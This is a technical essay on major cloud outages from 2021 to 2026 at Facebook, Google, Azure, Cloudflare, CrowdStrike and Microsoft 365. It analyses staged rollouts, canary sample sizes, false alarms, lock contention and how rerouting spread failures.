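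On 4 October 2021, Facebook staff doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres instead. A bug in Facebook's tool for auditing such commands kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021). Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their own addresses from the internet. The name servers still worked, but nobody could reach them, so this too was a case of failing closed. Data Center Dynamics reports that the outage lasted seven hours, and that the repair was slower because employees were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's login system.

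Azure Front Door failed twice in October 2025, although Microsoft rolled out customers' settings in stages, with automatic health checks. On 7 October the protection system blocked a faulty piece of configuration. Two days later, engineers who were clearing up the blocked records by hand bypassed the system and released the fault, which disrupted about 6 per cent of the service in Europe and 16 per cent in Africa. On 29 October, two versions of Microsoft's software together produced another incompatible configuration. This one went through the normal health checks and passed them all, because the servers reported success before they ran the clean-up step that crashed them. By the time the servers crashed, the configuration had been rolled out worldwide and the system had saved it as its "last known good" copy. The crash took down the main process on each server, and reloading hundreds of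 thousands of customers' settings took about four and a half hours.

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 began with a program for cleaning up customers' address blocks. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it will carry traffic for those addresses. The program was supposed to request the list of blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent an empty value where the server expected a word. The server treated this as a request for all blocks, and the program started deleting them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

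The program worked through the list and removed about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes. At that rate it would have needed about three and a quarter hours for the whole list. Engineers noticed because one of Cloudflare's own websites stopped working. They stopped the program before it finished, but its slow pace was just how the deletion job ran, and nothing checked customers' services between deletions. Repair took far longer than the deletions. Most customers had lost only the announcement of their addresses and could in principle restore it themselves through the dashboard. For about 300 blocks, the program had also deleted the records of which Cloudflare services used them, and engineers had to rebuild those records. The hosting service Laravel (2026) tried the dashboard but found the option unavailable, and its customers waited about three and a quarter hours.

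### The six outages compared

The table covers the worse of the two Azure failures. Times are measured from the first effect on customers, except Google's, which are measured from when Google says the incident started. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025) gives the start and end times for Azure, and TierZero (2025) gives the time when Microsoft froze further changes. Both sources relay Microsoft's timeline.

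| Outage | Trigger | Staged | Not staged | Time to worldwide effect | Time to diagnosis | Time to recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command | Nothing reported | The command | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 7 h |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy record with blank fields | Code, by region | Policy data | Seconds | 10 min | From 40 min; up to 2 h 40 min in a large region |
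| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Incompatible customer settings | Code, over weeks; settings, over minutes | Nothing | About 5–10 min, the usual length of a rollout | Not disclosed; changes frozen after 1 h 49 min | 8 h 24 min |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized feature file | Database permissions | The feature file | Minutes; no exact figure | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min for most traffic; 5 h 38 min for all services |
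| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | Larger buffer | The switch-off | 1 min | Under 24 min | 25 min |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Request with an empty value | Nothing reported | The deletions | Never; a quarter of blocks in 50 min | 50 min | 5 h 7 min |

Cloudflare accounts for half the rows partly because it publishes so much. The blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls Cloudflare's outage reports the most detailed in the industry. Facebook chose to disclose little. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* called the company's first statement "largely uninformative". When Communications of the ACM later asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add to its blog post. Readers therefore can't infer from the blanks in Facebook's row how quickly its engineers worked.

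Even detailed accounts of these outages need checking. Tuber and Trumic say the February outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour longer than their own timeline shows. Cloudflare later said the November failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but its first published timeline shows most traffic down or unreliable for about three hours. Its December report puts the affected traffic at 28 per cent in one place and describes errors for "nearly all of our customer base" in another. Explanations can also change. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Microsoft review that blamed the Azure outage of 29 October on "an inadvertent tenant configuration change", which suggests a person's mistake. In December, Tiwari and colleagues described defects in Microsoft's software that produced bad data after a particular sequence of changes.

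Every outage in the table began with a configuration change or an operational command, so the table can't show what share of all cloud outages have such causes. It is better evidence of which protections were missing when such a change went wrong.

### Which safeguards were missing

The most common gap was the lack of staged rollouts for data. Google's policy record, Cloudflare's feature file and the December switch-off all went everywhere without being tried on a smaller group first. The February deletions were gradual but unchecked. Facebook's command cut every connection, although the company's account doesn't show whether staff could have tried it on one part of the backbone. Azure did use stages, but its outage shows that they must last long enough for damage to appear, and that health checks must cover the step that causes it.

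Input validation failed almost as often. Google's system accepted blank fields, and Cloudflare's address server accepted an empty value and interpreted it in the most destructive way. Facebook's validator had a bug. In several cases the bad input came from the operator's own software, which programmers tend to trust more than user input. Cloudflare has since resolved to check configuration files it generates itself as strictly as files from users. Such checks wouldn't have caught everything, since the instruction to switch off the testing tool in December was well formed.

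In four of the six outages, those at Google and Azure and both 2025 Cloudflare cases, software failed because it had no safe way to handle bad or missing data. Ignoring the extra features or keeping the previous file when the size limit was exceeded would have prevented most of the November damage, but none of the other outages involved a size limit. At Facebook and in the February outage, the machines correctly carried out a destructive instruction, so a cap on how much one command may remove would have been more useful. Cloudflare plans a similar safeguard, a circuit breaker that halts changes when they withdraw addresses too fast or too broadly.

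Only Google reported a missing feature flag, and Cloudflare's December outage shows the risk of relying on switches too much. Cloudflare's engineers followed the written procedure and used a kill switch that had helped them in past incidents. But nobody had ever applied the switch to that type of rule, so it triggered code that had never run. Using an off switch is itself a configuration change, and the change often reaches every server quickly because people need the switch most in an emergency.

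All four companies also lost tools that depended on the failed systems. Google couldn't post its first public notice for about an hour because the outage had taken down its status service, and some customers lost the monitoring that would have shown them what was wrong. Most Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to the dashboard in November because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Microsoft had to move its Azure management portal off Front Door before administrators could get back in.

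### Repairs, and what they cost in speed

After the December outage, Cloudflare put its repairs ahead of all other work under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small". The main aim was to roll out configuration changes in the same controlled way as code. This work led to the February outage. The faulty clean-up program was meant to replace a risky manual task with a safer automated one, but it went live before the controlled rollouts that might have limited the damage. Cloudflare's engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not what would happen when the program acted by itself.

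Cloudflare has since built a tool called Snapstone, which applies gradual rollout, health monitoring and automatic rollback to configuration changes by default. Cloudflare admits that each team previously had to arrange these protections itself, and not all did. The company says the engineering work is now complete, but its effectiveness will be tested when another faulty file is released.

Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes on Front Door for a week after 29 October, then let them through with more stages and longer waits, so that a change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network. Tiwari and colleagues describe this delay as temporary and planned to cut it to nearly its earlier level once each server had a "Food Taster", a separate process that loads every new configuration before the processes that serve customers do. If the Food Taster crashes, the server keeps its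 old settings and goes on working. The Food Taster receives no customer traffic, so it could still miss a defect that appears only when real requests arrive.

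## Staged rollout and canary testing: how they work and what they can detect

Some defects appear only under real traffic, so a supplier can find them only by letting some users run the new version. A staged rollout keeps this first group small. Engineers call this group the canary, after the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of poisonous gas. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* includes evaluation in its definition of canarying, so releasing a change to a few servers and then to the rest, without comparing results in between, does not count.

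### The procedure

A staged rollout repeats one experiment on larger and larger groups:

1. Divide the machines or users into rings, from small to large. The first ring, the canary, should resemble the rest.
2. Decide in advance which signals count as harm (crashes, failed requests, slow responses) and how big a difference will stop the rollout.
3. Release the change to the next ring, and keep a comparable control group on the old version.
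4. Wait. During this bake time, collect the same signals from both groups.
5. If the ring with the change does worse than the control group by more than the agreed margin, return it to the old version and look for the cause.
6. Otherwise promote the change, which means going back to step 3 with a larger ring, until everyone has it.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a test for configuration changes that began on 20 servers and continued on a full cluster of thousands. Among other signals, the test compared the click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click on, with the rate on servers that still had the old configuration. Twenty servers are enough to show that a change crashes everything, but detecting a small drop in clicks takes thousands.

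Microsoft's Azure uses more rings. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists them in order: a staging environment, a canary, a pilot group, a region with light traffic, a busier region, half of the paired regions and then the other half. Updating the pairs in halves presumably means that, until the last stage, a customer with copies in both regions of a pair has one that the change hasn't reached.

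Meta now uses a whole region of data centres as a canary. According to its *Limiting the Blast Radius*, the company has more than 20 regions and can lose one without users noticing. Meta's system first tests a new configuration on individual services for 10 to 20 minutes, then sends it to one randomly chosen region and watches that region for ten minutes. If the region fails, engineers move its users elsewhere. An automatic switch then blocks further tests of the change, because another test could take down a second region while the first was still out of service.

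### Comparing like with like

The control group matters because a small canary barely affects the overall numbers. In Google's worked example, a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests and receives 5 per cent of the traffic. The overall error rate is then only 1 per cent (0.20 × 0.05), which may look like normal variation. The fault is obvious when engineers plot the two versions separately. Monitoring therefore has to record which version handled each request, since a company that tracks only totals can miss the fault.

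A simpler method is to update everything and compare the service before and after. Google advises against this because many other things change over time. A Monday morning release, for example, would be compared with the weekend. Comparing two groups at the same time removes most of that problem. But if the canary and the control group share a database, a bad canary can slow the database and make both groups look equally bad.

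Several changes are usually spreading across a large cloud at once. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day in 2018, while hardware faults and network glitches constantly produced unrelated errors. Gandalf, the monitoring system that Li and colleagues built for Azure, uses the past 30 days of data to predict how often each type of fault should occur, then flags hours in which the count is more than four standard deviations from the prediction. Next, it identifies the likely cause. A fault counts as evidence against every change that reached the same machine shortly beforehand, with the most weight on the last hour. Faults that were already happening before a change arrived count as evidence that the change was not the cause. The system also checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the change. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases estimates whether the damage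 is serious enough to stop the rollout.

A canary test can detect only problems that affect the signals it monitors. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen signals at most, and preferring those that users would notice. For a website, failed requests and slow responses are good signals, while processor use is a poor one because a harmless change can raise it. A canary that runs at a quiet hour will probably miss performance defects, which tend to appear only under heavy load.

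### How many machines a canary needs

Suppose a change crashes one machine in every 1,000, and nothing else causes that kind of crash. If p is the frequency of the fault and n is the number of machines in the canary, the chance of seeing at least one crash is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a given machine is fine is (1 − p), so the chance that all n machines are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is not is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 machines, this last figure is only 63 per cent, even though such a group averages one crash. It reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 machines. In general, a canary needs about 3/p machines for a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault.

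By the same rule, if 3,000 machines run a change without a crash, engineers can be fairly confident that it crashes fewer than one machine in 1,000. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 8,500 crashes among 8.5 million machines, the number that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure. To rule out a fault that hits one machine in 100,000, engineers would need a canary of about 300,000 machines.

Most signals are harder to read than this because the old version sometimes fails too. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of machines crash on a normal day and the new version raises the rate to 0.2 per cent. Under the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the canary and the control group each need about 23,500 machines for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the change is harmless.

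With groups of that size, the control group would have about 23 or 24 crashes and the canary about 47. Both counts vary by chance, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 8.4, so the expected gap of 23.5 is 2.8 standard deviations. A gap has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The expected gap is 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, which gives the test an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference.

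The new version adds the same number of crashes in both examples, one per 1,000 machines. When there are also background crashes, the canary has to be roughly eight times as large, and it still misses the fault one time in five. Smaller effects are much harder to detect, because the number of machines needed grows with the square of the precision required. Detecting a rise in the crash rate from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent would take about 1.6 million machines in each group. Most staged rollouts have a control group much larger than the canary, which reduces the number of machines needed in the canary, but not to a few hundred.

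These formulas assume the canary is a random sample. If one machine in 1,000 crashes because it has a particular network card, a random canary of 3,000 will contain about three such machines, while 3,000 identical servers in one building may contain none. Azure's later rings exist partly for this reason. Li and colleagues describe an update that passed every early ring and then failed in a region in the south of France, where it exposed a compatibility bug in another component. Gandalf stopped the rollout there after the fault affected three customer subscriptions.

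The formulas also apply only if somebody can recognise the fault when it occurs. Trials of model behaviour are harder because, unlike a crash, a slightly worse answer from a chatbot isn't easy to count.

### False alarms

A team can add signals or tests to catch more faults, but each one will occasionally fail a harmless change. If a canary has 12 independent signals, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a harmless change will set off at least one of them 46 per cent of the time. Gandalf monitors more than 2,000 types of fault hour by hour, or some 48,000 comparisons a day, so its threshold of four standard deviations makes sense. Chance would produce about 2,400 alarms a day at the 5 per cent level, but only about three at four standard deviations if the counts followed a normal distribution. Gandalf's later steps can discard some of those.

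Meta ran into this problem when it expanded AutoCanary, which tests a configuration change on the services that read it and blocks the change if any test fails. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* gives a hypothetical example in which a safe change passes all three tests 86 per cent of the time. Adding three more tests lowers that to 23 per cent, mainly because one of the new tests is unreliable. Without that test the figure is 76 per cent, so the unreliable test passes safe changes only about 30 per cent of the time.

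To find such tests, Meta regularly runs every test on a configuration file that no program reads, so any failure is a false alarm. AutoCanary then skips the tests that fail too often. Meta writes that the average failure rate of individual tests fell by more than two thirds, and that it has since seen one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

False alarms also do harm because engineers learn to ignore warnings. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google uses to judge canaries and reports that people have overruled it and released broken software. The system gives only a pass or a fail because its designers didn't want each team to make up its own rules for acting on a probability. It also learns what is normal for each program, so it stops failing releases over a harmless oddity. Someone who keeps retrying a dangerous release can therefore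 train the system to pass it.

A similar case at Azure ended better. Gandalf stopped an update to the service that handles customers' requests for computing resources, because errors were appearing in a different component. The team thought from experience that the errors were unrelated, so the release manager asked to override the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the next ring for the same reason. The team looked more closely, found that its update was at fault, and had a fix out by the time customers in the pilot regions reported problems. The second ring was useful because it repeated a result the team had dismissed in the first.

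### What the published systems have achieved

Nearly all the evidence that staging works comes from companies describing their own tools. The evidence is consistent, but the numbers take some care to interpret.

Li and colleagues report that Azure blocked 99.2 per cent of suspicious rollouts before they reached the production regions, and the rest soon afterwards. This percentage covers only rollouts that Gandalf flagged, so it shows how early the system raised its alarms but not how many faults it missed. In 2018 the system caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on the machines hosting customers' programs. For this software, its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 92.4 per cent and its recall (the share of real faults that it caught) was 100 per cent. The recall figure means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so the system could have missed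 smaller faults without lowering it. The period is unclear, since the paper gives it as eight months but dates it from January to November.

For the services through which customers manage their machines, the paper reports a precision of 94.9 per cent and a recall of 99.8 per cent. In more than 1,200 rollouts of these services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. The precision is right, at 37 correct alarms out of 39. But recall usually means the share of real faults caught, which here is also 37 out of 39, or 94.9 per cent. That is still a very good result. The published 99.8 per cent seems to be the share of all rollouts in which the system didn't miss a fault, which is bound to be high when most rollouts have no fault.

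Google's system was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day by 2018. Davidovič and Beyer write that it had likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal review, and that groups not using it had noticeably more such outages. Those groups may differ in other ways, such as being less careful in general. The team considered an experiment in which it would ignore a random selection of failed canaries and measure the damage, but decided against it because the size of an outage depends on too many other things for the result to be clear. Instead, the team went through the reports on major outages, looking for ones that the system could have prevented and didn't.

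Others give rougher figures. The navigation app Waze estimated that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. Meta says its regional canary has prevented at least half a dozen major outages. In one case, an engineer had set a time limit too low, which broke logins throughout the test region but nowhere else.

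In early 2024, only about 5 per cent of Meta's configuration changes went through its regional canary. The company makes more than 100,000 such changes a day, many of them automatically, and many of its systems were built on the assumption that a new setting would reach every server at once. Some months later the share had passed 15 per cent. Two outages that year made the news, and Meta traces both to changes that had skipped adequate checks. The share of changes that go through a canary may therefore matter more than how sophisticated the canary is.

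Staging can also help engineers trace a fault that it failed to catch. Meta's system records where and when it tested each configuration change. If errors appeared in one region at noon and in another at quarter past, engineers can search for changes tested in those regions at those times, which usually cuts hundreds of candidates to between one and five.

### The CrowdStrike file with a first ring of 1 per cent

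If CrowdStrike had sent its July 2024 file first to a random 1 per cent of the machines that later crashed, and had stopped when they failed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The harm would probably have fallen more than 100-fold, because technicians could have reached 85,000 scattered machines much sooner.

The estimate depends on the ring being representative. A ring of Macs, or of Windows computers with a sensor older than version 7.11, would have had no failures, and the file would have gone on to everyone else. How the company picks the ring also determines who is affected. If it picks individual machines, a hospital with 2,000 computers loses about 20, whereas if it picks whole customers, one hospital in 100 loses all its computers.

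It also depends on CrowdStrike noticing that the crashed computers had stopped reporting. If the company had watched only the total number of connected sensors, the loss of an entire 1 per cent ring could have looked like normal weekly variation, as in Google's example of the hidden error rate. Counting the ring's sensors separately would have made the loss obvious.

The last assumption is that CrowdStrike would have waited long enough. The named-pipe events that triggered the crash are routine on Windows, so many of the machines would probably have failed within minutes. With a much rarer trigger, CrowdStrike would have had to wait longer.

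A ring of 1 per cent was also far bigger than this fault required. When nearly every machine crashes, p is close to one and a handful of machines is enough to detect the problem. A first ring of 1,000 varied computers would have revealed it with at most 1,000 crashes. Large rings are useful for rare faults, so it makes sense to start very small and grow quickly, from 1,000 machines to 1 per cent, then 10 per cent, then all.

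CrowdStrike has since adopted a procedure of this kind for its detection rules, beginning with a canary. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) lists the new ring process as complete on 6 August, 18 days after the crash, so adding the stages evidently didn't take years of engineering.

### When waiting does more harm than a bad release

Security companies have a serious objection to staged rollouts. A detection rule protects nobody until it arrives, and an attack can spread in minutes, before the bake time is over. Staging may also help the attacker, who can study the rule on a machine in the first ring while the others are still unprotected. Meta accepts part of this argument, although it has an interest in promoting its own canary. It compares a delayed security setting to a front door that locks 20 minutes after you leave the house, and it doesn't expect to ever send all its changes through the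 regional test. Settings that direct traffic away from overloaded servers are also urgent, because delaying them can cause an outage.

Whether to wait depends on which harm is larger. Staging is worth the delay if

attack rate × harm per attack × waiting time < chance of a bad release × chance that the canary catches it × harm per bad update

The attack rate is the chance per hour that an unprotected machine suffers an attack that the new rule would have stopped. The left side is therefore the expected harm from leaving one machine unprotected during the wait, and the right side is the expected damage that the canary prevents on that machine. Both sides would be multiplied by the number of machines outside the first ring, so that number cancels out. A supplier with a million customers therefore faces the same choice as one with a thousand, although the larger supplier's mistakes are harder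 to repair.

Suppose that a bad update costs ten hours of work per machine, a successful attack costs 1,000 hours, and the canary catches nine bad releases out of ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the situation:

| Situation | Attacks per machine per hour | Chance that the release is bad | Cost of one hour's wait, per machine | Saving from staging, per machine | Longest wait worth making |
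| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine rule | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 hours | 0.009 hours | 9 hours |
| Fast-spreading attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 hours | 0.009 hours | About 5 minutes |
| Same attack, rule written in a hurry | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.1 hours | 0.045 hours | 27 minutes |

For the routine rule, a one-hour canary protecting a million machines loses 1,000 hours of work and saves 9,000. The objection is right in the second row, where waiting an hour does more harm than good. But emergency fixes are often rushed, and in the third row a release five times as likely to be bad justifies waiting five times as long.

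The inequality treats the canary's success rate as fixed, but the rate rises with the waiting time, fastest in the first minutes. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic problems on Azure appeared within an hour of the rollout, so the tenth hour of waiting adds much less safety than the first, while the delay does just as much harm. The calculation also depends on estimates that a supplier may not have. CrowdStrike could have looked up how often its past rules had caused trouble, but it would mostly have had to guess the damage from an attack that had just begun.

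One answer to the objection is to make the stages short. Google's system needs at least five minutes of data, Gandalf's quick analysis takes about five minutes, and Meta's regional test takes ten. Meta says more than 95 per cent of its configuration changes reach production in under half an hour. Stages this short can catch only faults that are frequent and appear quickly, but the CrowdStrike fault was probably one of those. The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, long enough for several ten-minute stages.

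Suppliers can also keep a separate path for emergencies. Azure's response to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in early 2018, shows what such a path might look like. Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly. Because the update moved through the rings faster than usual, Li and colleagues adjusted Gandalf to raise an alarm at the slightest sign of trouble, and the teams involved watched the rollout as it happened. The extra false alarms were acceptable because enough engineers were available to investigate each one. An emergency path is only safe if routine changes stay off it. CrowdStrike in July 2024 and Cloudflare in December 2025 both sent routine changes down such a path.

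Some checks are so quick that no emergency justifies skipping them. A supplier can load a file on a few of its own computers before release, with the same software that customers run and some realistic activity, and see whether the computers keep running. This takes minutes at most. It wouldn't detect a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, but it would probably have stopped the July file. The release tool should enforce this check, because people are most tempted to skip it when they are in a hurry, which is also when they are most likely to have made a mistake.

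## Defects that pass every stage, and updates that are hard to undo

In July 2026 Microsoft began releasing a change to the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its package of email, chat and office programs. The rollout took several weeks, in stages, and showed no problems. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months. On 12 November those servers began to fail, and customers around the world had little or no access to their email for almost 24 hours. Staged rollout can stop a fault that appears during the rollout, but this one appeared after every server had the change, and there was no quick way to restore the old version.

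Microsoft first said that a recent network change had exposed a problem with an earlier capacity upgrade, and early reports such as *Microsoft Says Microsoft 365 Outage Is Fully Resolved* repeated this. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, replaces that account and attributes the outage to a latent defect in the Windows software on the gateway servers. A latent defect is a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur.

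### The outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

A gateway server accepts connections from programs such as Outlook and passes them to the service behind it. Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems with different designs, and many of its services can switch between them when something goes wrong. Exchange Online, the email service, can use only the primary one. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the July change was a fix for an earlier problem on the primary gateway.

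The times below come from that article and from three summaries of the final report: 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 November, 01:07 | A routing problem in the eastern United States makes Teams, the chat and meeting service, time out. Teams automatically moves to the primary gateway |
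| Next 15 hours | Isolated servers fail in some regions |
| 16:20 | Exchange Online begins to fail, and engineers receive a high-priority alert |
| 19:20 | Engineers conclude that missing servers, and not extra traffic, are overloading the rest |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other attempted repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the gateway |
| 16:10 | The disruption ends |
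| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

On 12 November, Teams had moved, nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says that this combination was within normal operating limits and would have been harmless without the defect. It had earlier attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. IBTimes UK adds that Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service at the time. That deployment therefore helped to expose the defect in a different update.

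Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the product, wrote on 16 November that more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive at the worst point. He named no region, so Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* and other early articles applied this figure, the most quoted one, to the whole gateway. That needs correcting, because IBTimes UK and El Cronista, which both worked from the final report, apply it to North America only. The failure did spread to other regions, but the figure doesn't measure how badly it affected them.

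Estimates of the financial damage are rough, and the two given here are not counts of claims. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS put insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express (2026). Much of the harm from an outage is uninsured. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group, which puts total losses at about $7 billion.

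### Lock contention

A server with many processor cores handles many connections at once. If two tasks change the same shared data at the same moment, they can corrupt it, so programmers protect the data with a lock. Only the task that holds the lock can access the data, and the others wait. Lock contention occurs when so many tasks need the same lock that they spend much of their time waiting. In November this happened inside a Windows process that handles incoming connections.

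Suppose each connection holds the lock for 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The server then can't accept more than 200,000 connections a second, however many cores it has. Delays grow steeply as it approaches that limit. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying holding times, the average wait for the lock is

holding time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the lock is in use. When the lock is in use half the time, a connection waits 5 microseconds on average. At 90 per cent it waits 45, and at 99 per cent it waits 495. If connections keep arriving faster than the lock can admit them, the queue grows without limit, and every waiting connection takes up memory. With some kinds of lock, waiting tasks also check again and again whether it is free, which uses up processor time. IBTimes UK reports that the gateway servers ran out of both processor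 capacity and memory.

The same arithmetic shows how a load test on a smaller machine can miss the problem. Suppose each connection needs 200 microseconds of a core's time in total. A server with 16 cores can then handle at most 80,000 connections a second, and at that rate the lock is in use only 40 per cent of the time. Engineers who push this server to its limit will see busy cores and short waits for the lock. A server with 64 cores has enough processing power for 320,000 connections a second, but the lock limits it to 200,000. These numbers are invented, but Microsoft's explanation is similar. According to iTnews, Microsoft said its laboratories had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

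Besides the hardware, Microsoft blamed the "traffic mix" in its laboratories, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026). Some kinds of connection may need a lock more often or hold it for longer, so a test with a realistic number of connections can still put too little load on the lock. Moving Teams to the primary gateway changed the pattern of traffic as well as the amount.

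### What a quiet bake time shows

The worldwide deployment presumably included the newer machines that the laboratories lacked, and it carried real traffic for more than 2,000 hours, far longer than a normal bake time. But the conditions that would expose the defect apparently never occurred together during that time.

A canary tests a change only under the conditions that occur during its bake time. If nothing goes wrong, engineers can conclude that the change rarely fails under those conditions, but the result puts no upper limit on how often it fails under different ones. Engineers may have other reasons to expect it to work there, such as the simplicity of the code.

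Each of the November conditions was ordinary by itself. North American traffic peaks every working day, and Microsoft describes both the move of Teams and the reduced capacity as part of normal operations. But combinations of ordinary conditions can still be rare. Suppose traffic is at its peak in one hour out of four, capacity is low in one hour out of 20, and Teams is on the primary gateway in one hour out of 100. If the three are independent, they coincide in one hour out of 8,000, or about once in 11 months. A three-week rollout would then have about a 6 per cent chance of including such an hour, and a three-month rollout about 24 per cent. The real chances would be lower, because each condition tends to last for several hours, so the dangerous hours come in clusters.

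A larger canary would not have solved this. The rule that a canary needs about 3/p machines to catch a fault of frequency p treats each machine as a separate trial. That works for a fault tied to an unusual network card, because a larger canary is likely to include more of those cards. But all the machines in a region share the same evening, maintenance schedule and Teams failover. In an hour without the dangerous combination, testing a million servers provides no more information about it than testing one. The sample size is therefore the number of hours, and under the invented figures a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault would take about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years.

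A partial rollout can also hide this kind of failure. While only a tenth of the servers have a defective change, the rest can take over when some of the defective ones lock up, and users may notice nothing. Each stage of the rollout leaves fewer unchanged servers to take over, so the danger grows. Careful monitoring should still reveal that servers with the change fail more often, but only if the conditions that make them fail occur while some servers are still running without it.

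Engineers can create the missing conditions deliberately. They can take servers out of service at a busy time, move another product's traffic onto the rest, and watch what happens while ready to reverse both steps. This would have been a more informative test of the July change than another month of waiting. But engineers can't test everything this way. With 20 conditions, there are 1,140 possible combinations of three, and somebody has to guess which ones matter. Google's outage of June 2025 was simpler, since the faulty code had never run before it crashed and a single record with blank fields would have exposed it.

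In hindsight, Microsoft had a warning on 12 November, when isolated servers failed after Teams moved and before the main outage began. But single servers often fail in a large system, and Lamanna said this component had been through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures, according to a memo that IBTimes UK describes. Engineers who are used to such failures have little reason to treat a few more as a sign of a new problem.

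### How rerouting spread the failure

When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management sends that server's users to working servers, which normally hides the fault from them. In November this rerouting spread the fault, because each failed server left more work for the others.

The load on each working server is the total traffic divided by the number of working servers. In the table, the load is 1 when traffic is normal and every server is working. The example assumes that a server locks up when its load goes above 1.5, and that Teams and the daily peak together add a fifth to the traffic. The 14 per cent is the only figure that comes from Microsoft.

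| Situation | Traffic | Working servers | Load per server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 14% of capacity out of service | 1.0 | 86% | 1.16 |
| The same, with extra traffic | 1.2 | 86% | 1.40 |
| A further 6% fail | 1.2 | 80% | 1.50 |
| Half have failed | 1.2 | 50% | 2.40 |
| Four fifths have failed | 1.2 | 20% | 6.00 |

In the third row, every server is still below its limit, and users would notice nothing. But if slightly more than 6 per cent of the servers fail for any reason, the load on the rest passes 1.5. More servers then lock up, which raises the load on the others again, and nothing in the system stops the process. With full capacity and normal traffic, a third of the servers would have to fail before this began.

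A server's behaviour at its limit matters as much as how high the limit is. A well-designed server that receives 20 per cent too much traffic keeps working at full speed and refuses the excess, so most users still get through. Engineers call this load shedding. A server that locks up serves nobody, and its whole load moves to the other servers.

Microsoft divides the gateway into regions and thousands of capacity units, which are groups of servers meant to fail separately. These barriers should have contained the damage, but Lamanna wrote that they did not hold "due to a separate issue", which his post did not describe. IBTimes UK reported that when North America ran out of working capacity, its traffic moved to other regions and overloaded them too.

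Dividing a system into regions protects it best when the regions fail for different reasons. After a fire in one data centre, the others still work and can take its users. In November every region was running the July change, so the regions that received the extra traffic had the same weakness as the one that had just failed. A strict barrier would have kept North American traffic out, but in a milder failure, when other regions could safely help, it would leave North American customers without email for longer. Microsoft has to decide how much traffic one region may send to another, and the safe amount depends on whether the regions could share a defect.

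The second gateway gave better protection because it differed from the first. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to it and recovered early, and Rediff reports that Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online had no second gateway, and calendars and other features that use Exchange data remained impaired.

Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams reacts to failures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). IBTimes UK also lists load shedding. These measures don't depend on finding the next defect in advance.

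### Overload that outlasts its trigger

By the early hours of 13 November in North America, the evening's traffic had gone and Teams was no longer using the primary gateway. But when engineers put servers back into service, waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers and they stopped responding again.

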